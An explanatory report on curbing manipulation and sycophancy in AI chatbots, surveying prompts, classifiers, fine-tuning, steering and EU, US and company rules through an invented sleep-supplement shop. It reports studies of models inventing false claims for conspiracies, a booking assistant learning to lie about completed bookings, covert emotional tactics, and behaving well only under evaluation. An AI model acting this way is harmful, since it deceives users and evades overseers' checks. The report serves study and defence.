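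The easiest intervention is to tell the model how to behave in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. The prompt might supply relevant facts, list techniques to avoid, include examples of good replies, and give the model a role, such as a neutral news reporter. El-Sayed and colleagues think this is worth doing but warn that it is fragile and that it's often unclear why one wording works and another fails.

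Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple instruction of this kind in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. In one experiment, the researchers told the model always to use accurate and truthful arguments.

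| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief change when it argued for the theory | Belief change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard model, allowed to lie | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

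The instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracies by more than half and had little effect on its power to debunk them. Part of the reason is that the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the accurate model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

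This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims did not make political chatbots more persuasive. The difference is probably due to the subject matter. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so a model that sticks to the truth has little to say in their favour, while both sides of a policy debate usually have plenty of true arguments. An instruction to be accurate should therefore help most when the facts clearly favour one side. For example, it should limit a model's ability to promote a supplement that doesn't work more than one that works for some people.

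Instructions are much weaker when the user wants the opposite. Jose and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system prompt to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda. When they then asked it for propaganda, their detector classified 99% of the articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. Costello and colleagues' participants were not asking the model to lie to them, and neither are the sleep shop's customers, so a system prompt may protect those customers reasonably well. It offers little protection against someone who wants manipulative messages to send to other people.

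A business can also undermine its own instructions. In tests on DeepSeek-V3.2, Yue and colleagues found that compliance-focused instructions tended to reduce the most damaging kinds of manipulation, but goal-focused ones could push the model from open manipulation towards more covert emotional tactics. A shop that tells its assistant to be honest and also to sell as much as possible may therefore get covert emotional manipulation.

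### Classifiers that block or warn

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as text that contains fearmongering and text that doesn't. An LLM judge is one kind, but El-Sayed and colleagues warn that people who want manipulative output can get around it. Developers usually get better results by training a model on labelled examples, typically between 100 and 10,000. By 2024 Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation software, had trained classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation.

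A classifier used as a filter checks each reply before the user sees it. If it finds a banned technique, the system can delete the reply or have the model generate another. This works well for techniques with recognisable wording, such as threats and appeals to guilt, but poorly for omissions, such as leaving out the two unfavourable studies. The filter also depends on accurate labels, and detectors make many mistakes on difficult cases.

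The system could instead pass the label on to the user. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, their chat interface for labelling manipulative tactics, which they had simplified based on their interviews. They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. For about half of them, DISARM interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

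People who had no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. Those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their willingness to follow its advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of its ethics and reliability. Many never argued with the chatbot. About 40% of their messages continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

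The effect is large, but the labels were unusually good because they came from the chatbot's own plan rather than a detector. The researchers also tested all of the interface's features together in a single session, so the initial warning alone may account for much of the result.

The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so people may have learned to resist manipulative arguments in particular, or they may have discounted everything they read after the warning. The difference matters for the sleep assistant, because wrongly labeling its advice to see a doctor as manipulative could lead a sick person to ignore that advice. Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the deception.

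Corrections can also help after a conversation. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a new conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims brought conspiracy belief down by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But a developer has to know which claims were false and reach the user before the user acts on them.

### Training against a technique

A business that builds a product on a model may not use the developer's filter, but training changes the model itself. Costello and colleagues' last experiment, which gave four models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, suggests how much training can matter. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in at least 88% of conversations, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and belief fell by 14 points. The experiment doesn't show which part of OpenAI's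 training produced this behaviour.

Jose and colleagues compared three training methods directly. They built pairs of articles on the same topic, one written as propaganda and one not, and used them to train Llama 3.1:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses only the neutral articles, which the model learns to imitate.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses both articles in each pair, and makes the model more likely to write the neutral one and less likely to write the other.
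- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** does both in a single process.

They then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new topics.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods did far better than the instruction in the system prompt, and ORPO did best. DPO left twice as many propaganda articles as SFT but slightly fewer techniques in each, so a developer who looked at only one column might choose the wrong method. Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing which model had written them. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were.

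The five techniques were among the most common news labels and included loaded language, flag-waving and appeal to fear, but not selective evidence. The researchers did not measure whether the new articles persuaded fewer readers, or whether the trained model could still write a moving appeal for a good cause.

Developers can train a model on ratings instead of writing example answers for everything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. A classifier can replace the raters, for example by subtracting points whenever it detects an appeal to guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues see a problem with human raters, because much manipulation works without people noticing it. A rater who enjoys a compliment may score the reply highly and so teach the model to flatter.

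Raters may deserve less of the blame for chatbots' sycophancy than this common explanation gives them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Such models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally to produce the replies that people or other judges prefer. The models' sycophancy scores before this last stage, preference training, were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

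If other models are similar, a developer who improves only the ratings will be too late to prevent most of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing better data for every stage of training. But their result doesn't mean that human raters are good at spotting flattery, so El-Sayed and colleagues' objection to ratings as a cure still applies. The three models were also fairly small, and companies that train on ratings from millions of users may get a different result.

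El-Sayed and colleagues also mention the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to avoid a behaviour might make that behaviour easier to bring out with the right prompt. They consider it unclear how often this happens.

### AI-assisted oversight

If people miss subtle manipulation, another AI system might help them find it. El-Sayed and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One model can criticise another's reply before a person rates it, or two models can debate and point out each other's tricks. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge and revise replies.

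Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy in a similar way. An automatic grader checked about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal advice. It found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

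The researchers therefore wrote artificial relationship problems in which the user criticises Claude's first answer or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and a separate copy graded them against the company's principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the resulting model, the researchers gave it the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and presented those versions' replies as its own. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

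In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, which may mean that training against a mechanism in one setting carries over to others. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. Claude also did the grading, so it could have missed the same kinds of flattery in both models.

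Grading single replies may not help with tactics that develop over several turns. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations, such as one in which a seller tries to get someone to view a house. This approach is better suited to an assistant that wins small commitments before making a large request.

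### Adjusting the model from inside

All of these methods depend on a person or program recognising manipulation in the text. Interpretability research instead studies the calculations inside a model. El-Sayed and colleagues note that this could still work if models became too subtle for people to judge, but that a network with billions of parameters is very hard to understand.

Researchers have made the most progress with sycophancy, using a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these when the model is about to agree with a user and when it is about to disagree, and calculate the difference:

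steering vector = average activations before disagreeing − average activations before agreeing

They then add the vector while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

If the averages were (3, 1) before disagreeing and (1, 2) before agreeing, the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it at full strength to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which should make the model disagree.

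Steering can greatly reduce sycophancy. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), it lowered the rate in all 30 configurations tested. In one of them, the rate for a small Llama model fell from 76.5% to 24.3%.

However, a model that disagrees more often isn't necessarily more honest. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked another small Llama model whether it agreed with opposite statements, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". On some topics, it usually agreed with both. Steering reduced this sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, even though the model had accepted these about as often before steering. Agreement fell by 20% across all the well-established facts tested. The steered model was less likely to confirm that the Earth is round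 or that vaccines do not cause autism.

The steering vector pushed against both sycophantic and factual agreement. A test that used only false statements would have missed the effect on factual agreement, because the model already rejected nearly all of those statements. Buchan also found that the model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, so they contained the information needed to separate them.

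Other results suggest that steering works better on some kinds of sycophancy than others. In *Beacon* (2025), it mostly removed open emotional agreement, but the errors that remained were increasingly hedged replies that avoided conflict. There were only 11 of these errors, so this is weak evidence. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a single vector cannot capture everything involved, and warns that too strong a correction can make a model needlessly argumentative. These experiments all concern agreement with the user, so they provide little evidence about whether steering would work on guilt or false urgency.

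### What gets past, and what gets lost

Blocking one technique may lead a model to use another. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on feedback from simulated users, and it learned to say that bookings had succeeded when they had not. When the researchers used another model to remove problematic examples from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

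A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that out of 100 customers, a false deadline persuades 30 to buy, an appeal to guilt persuades 25, and honest evidence persuades 20. Training gives the sleep assistant one point per sale, so it learns to use false deadlines. The developer then subtracts 0.2 points for each message with a false deadline, or 20 points across 100 customers. False deadlines now earn 10 points, but guilt still earns 25, so the assistant learns to use guilt. If the developer penalises guilt as well, honest evidence becomes the best option, unless another technique that isn't penalised sells better.

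A longer list of techniques reduces this problem. A better solution, if the business will accept it, is to stop rewarding the assistant for sales, which removes its incentive to find a substitute. Even when the assistant does switch techniques, users are still better off if the new one is less harmful or easier to resist.

Selective truth is harder to prevent. In Costello and colleagues' three experiments with GPT-4o, most of what the chatbot said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, even when it was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments, and by 5 points when the model was instructed to be accurate. Fact-checking each claim would find little to correct, because the chatbot could mislead by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting true statements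 side by side to imply something false.

An obvious next step is to tell the model to give a fair picture as well as accurate facts, but Costello and colleagues did not test this. This instruction would be easier to enforce on narrow subjects. The sleep shop could keep a file of all the trials of its supplement and require the assistant to summarise every one, but nobody could compile a similar file for every political question.

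Rules against emotional techniques can also suppress legitimate speech. For example, Jose and colleagues' detector for name-calling could flag a news report for quoting fans who called a goalkeeper "useless". A model trained to satisfy such detectors might stop giving frightening but accurate health warnings, or might answer a grieving user coldly. Developers can guard against this by including legitimate emotional messages in the tests and training data, so that the model loses points for removing them. Similarly, Buchan's test includes true statements, so that a model loses points for failing to agree with them.

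The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is sceptical about most of these methods. It describes the results of training as mixed, and many of the approaches as cumbersome and hard to evaluate. Training for truthfulness requires developers to define truth, and it can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. Training a model to support users' well-being is also difficult, because what people want in the moment may differ from what they would want after thinking about it. The report also finds that labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived. According to the report, any limits on manipulation are likely to restrict some useful educational, emotional and commercial applications too.

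Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Defining truth is a serious problem for contested political claims, but hardly for a claim about when a discount ends. The finding about labels doesn't contradict the later DISARM experiment, which tested explanations of which tactic a chatbot was using and why, not labels saying that an AI had written the text. The warning about useful applications is harder to answer, because researchers have mostly measured how much manipulation they removed and seldom what else they removed.

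### The six messages and their remedies

The sleep assistant's developer has an advantage over most of these researchers because the shop controls the prices, sales records, checkout page and commission. For several of the six messages, changing one of these would work better than changing the model. Nobody has tested these remedies on these messages, so the matches below are judgements based on the evidence above.

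| Message | Intervention most likely to stop the problem | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence | Keep the message, but instruct the assistant to disclose the commission | The assistant may still recommend this brand because it pays |
| Flattery | Train the model on replies that another model has graded for sycophancy | Subtle agreement that avoids conflict; some deserved praise may disappear |
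| False deadline | Let the assistant mention a deadline only if it appears in the shop's price records | Real deadlines that are too short for a careful decision |
| Favourable studies only | Require the assistant to summarise every trial in a complete file | Slanted emphasis, and any trials missing from the file |
| "Most people like you choose this" | Allow the claim only when sales records support it, and label it as social pressure | True figures that reveal little about whether the supplement works |
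| Pre-selected subscription | Leave the box on the checkout page empty | The assistant can still talk the user into ticking it |

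## How do laws and company policies use these lists?

The sleep shop could fix most of its six messages, but a shop that earns a commission may not want to. Some laws would force it to change a message only if the message was likely to cause serious harm, while others ban named techniques outright. Companies that develop AI models set their own rules, some of which depend on how well a model can manipulate people.

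### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. When the Act was still a draft, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) objected in *Regulating AI* that Article 5 did not specify which manipulation techniques it covered, and the final text does not list them either. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples, but they are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*.

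Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a case meets four conditions:

1. A company or person puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
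4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore requires both a mechanism and an outcome, with a plausible causal link between them. In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapy chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban does not apply, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The ban also would not apply if honest advice about counting calories harmed an underweight user, because that advice uses none of the three kinds of technique.

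| Kind of technique | What it means | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Influence that works outside a person's awareness | Images that flash by too fast to notice, masked sounds, hidden images, misdirection, altering a user's sense of time |
| Purposefully manipulative | Techniques that are designed to undermine free choice, or objectively aim to | Background sounds that raise anxiety, persuasive messages tailored with personal data |
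| Deceptive | False or misleading information that aims to deceive, or has that effect | A synthetic voice that imitates a friend, a system that behaves well only while under evaluation |

These examples barely overlap with the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Appeals to guilt and social pressure to conform could still qualify as purposefully manipulative, because the guidelines say that purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities. But a regulator would have to argue this in each case.

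The ban can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission includes systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban the same way. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip could count.

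Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Similarly, a chatbot that makes up a fact by mistake may not be using a deceptive technique. This defence is weaker in sensitive areas such as health, so an invented trial result from the sleep assistant would be harder to excuse than an invented film review.

### Proving distortion and harm

As in EU consumer law, a regulator can establish material distortion by showing that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets, without finding a customer who changed their mind. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the regulator can consider its effect on a particular individual instead.

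Even so, regulators need something to compare the decision with. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the chatbot told to manipulate led to two more investors per 100 people than the chatbot with only a covert goal, a difference that could be chance, and ten more than the written cards. The guidelines do not specify which comparison is right.

Significant harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether effects build up over time. But it also says the effect on individuals should always be "material and significant". Suppose the assistant's false deadline costs 100,000 customers €30 each. The total loss is €3 million, but a regulator might conclude that no customer suffered significant harm. The regulator could find significant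 harm if the same message led someone with an untreated illness to buy the supplement instead of seeing a doctor.

The penalties help explain why the threshold is high. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission concludes that the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

The law also leaves out some uses that the 2024 scheme covers. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to write a message guilt-tripping their partner has no duties under the Act if the use is purely personal, although the chatbot's provider still has duties.

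### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is also material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. However, a regulator does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired.

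The three categories leave out several weaknesses that make people easier to influence. Extreme poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too, so the ban could cover an airline chatbot that uses a passenger's lack of money to sell them a worse option. However, the European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and ordinary tiredness is presumably excluded for the same reason. Exploiting a lonely user may still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would also have to prove that the system used a technique covered by that provision.

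### Enforcement and a new ban

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experience with the prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November 2026. The Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about recent safety incidents and the companies' responses.

The EU has since added two provisions to Article 5. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, the first bans AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Unlike the manipulation ban, the consent rule describes what the system produces and does not require distorted behaviour or significant harm. Lawmakers can write a rule like this when the output is wrong in almost every case, which is true of very few persuasive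 techniques.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Act sets separate duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can comply. It treats harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This is one of four risks that companies must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI.

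Companies that sign the code must develop scenarios for how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They then estimate the risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it and assess it again. They repeat this until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code therefore mainly addresses what a model could do on a large scale, and would not stop a small shop from using that model to send customers a false deadline.

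On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties behind the code. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to develop ways to check them.

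### US laws that name techniques

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts about 100 US state bills on chatbots that year, 16 of which became law. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* finds that companion chatbot laws generally require measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. Many of the laws on companion chatbots focus on minors.

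The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has one of the more detailed lists. It names eight "manipulative engagement techniques" and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Technique in the Washington bill | Closest feature in the 2024 map |
|---|---|
| "Reminding or prompting the user to return" for emotional support or companionship | Relational statements |
| "Excessive praise" designed to create attachment or prolong use | Praise or flattery |
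| "Mimicking romantic partnership" or building romantic bonds | Relational statements; affective simulation |
| Simulating "distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete their account | Affective simulation; stimulation of negative emotions |
| Promoting "isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Alienation or othering (partly) |
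| "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents" or other trusted adults | None by that name |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | None by that name |
| Soliciting gifts or purchases as "necessary to maintain the relationship" | Threats (partly) |

The duty applies when the operator knows that a user is under 18 or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The techniques must cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship. Nobody has to show that the relationship harmed the child, which makes the list much easier to apply than Article 5. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* adds that individuals can sue under the law, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the state.

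De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with companion apps shows how much the choice of entries matters. The list clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" but may not cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest. That reply shows no distress, although a court might decide that it discourages users from taking breaks.

Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, argues that the list omits the most powerful technique, a chatbot referring to itself as "I". Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls the definitions too vague and asks for objective requirements that testers can check against concrete product features.

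The second criticism is fair for some entries. A transcript can show that a chatbot asked a child to keep a secret, but not when praise becomes "excessive" or what the developer designed the chatbot to do. Operators also only have to take "reasonable measures", so one bad reply may not break the law.

California's law lacks the stronger restrictions on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. Such rewards are easier to check for than excessive praise, because the reward schedule is part of the software. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues for requiring parental controls instead, because some virtual rewards are useful, such as a celebration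 when a child does well on a test.

### Two European proposals

The EU may soon regulate design more directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that two proposals from late 2026 are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) argues in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends* that this will be hard to test because dependency may develop over months of harmless-looking messages, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

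The proposal would also stop these chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. A provider can check whether it follows this rule without predicting anyone's feelings. The rule restricts a feature that could contribute to several mechanisms at once. The safety exception is important because a chatbot without access to a child's earlier messages about suicidal thoughts could miss a warning sign the next day. Roeingh sees another gap in the proposal, which does not expressly address training, even though training can make a model agreeable and human-like.

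The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, is more relevant to the sleep shop. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its ban on dark patterns would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents.

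Existing consumer law has a lower threshold than Article 5. It prohibits misleading practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if that decision causes no significant harm. A false deadline used to sell a €30 supplement is therefore a more natural case for a consumer authority than for an AI regulator.

### Company rules: capability and behaviour

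Google DeepMind's main rule on manipulation depends on a model's capability. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

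Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. Akbulut and colleagues found many manipulative cues when they told the same model to manipulate, but a model can try to manipulate often without being able to cause severe harm. The threshold is difficult to test because experiments can measure only harmless stand-ins for severe harm, such as petitions and small bonuses.

OpenAI originally took a similar approach. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of the most serious risks, but the April 2025 revision removed it from the tracked categories and left it to rules on model behaviour and product use. Under one of those rules, in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models must not steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. This is a rule about process, since a model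 can break it without harming anyone. It does not fully fit the sleep assistant, because the hidden agenda belongs to the shop rather than the model.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, also regulates the process of influence. It allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution, influence is suspect if Claude would not be willing to disclose it or if the person would be upset to discover it. The constitution also bars businesses from using Claude to manipulate customers against their own interests, for example through false urgency or threats.

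A behaviour rule can cover cases that are too minor for Article 5 or a capability threshold. But a company sets the rule only for its own product, so the sleep shop could avoid it by choosing another company's model. Outsiders can test whether a model follows the rule, but omissions, subtle flattery and slow influence are still hard to detect.

### The six messages under three rules

The table applies three of these rules to the sleep assistant. For the Washington law, it assumes that the user is 16 and that their nightly chats make the assistant count as a companion, because an ordinary customer service bot would probably be exempt. The entries are judgements about an invented case, not legal rulings.

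| Message | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Washington's list | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence | Allowed | Not listed | Evidence is allowed, but the hidden commission is a warning sign |
| Flattery | Probably allowed: significant harm is unlikely | Banned only if excessive and designed to create attachment or prolong use | Against the rules if insincere |
| False deadline | Deceptive, but probably allowed unless significant harm is likely | Not listed | Against the rules |
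| Favourable studies only | Possibly deceptive; banned only if significant harm is likely | Not listed | Against the rules if it creates a false impression |
| "Most people like you choose this" | Probably allowed | Not listed | Depends on whether the claim is relevant or exploits a bias |
| Pre-selected subscription | Probably allowed: significant harm is unlikely | Not listed | The rule does not cover the shop's checkout page |

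Washington's list covers almost nothing here because it targets emotional attachment, not misleading sales. It would apply if the assistant told the teenager that buying the supplement would keep their friendship alive. The constitution is the strictest of the three on the false deadline and the missing studies, but it can't prevent the ticked box because the model doesn't control that page.

The rules also require different evidence. The shop's price records could show that the deadline was false, which would be enough to find a breach of the constitution. Under Article 5, a regulator would also have to show that the deadline was likely to distort customers' decisions and cause significant harm. A court applying Washington's rule on flattery would need to know why the chatbot praised the user, which might require the developer's instructions, training data or internal tests.
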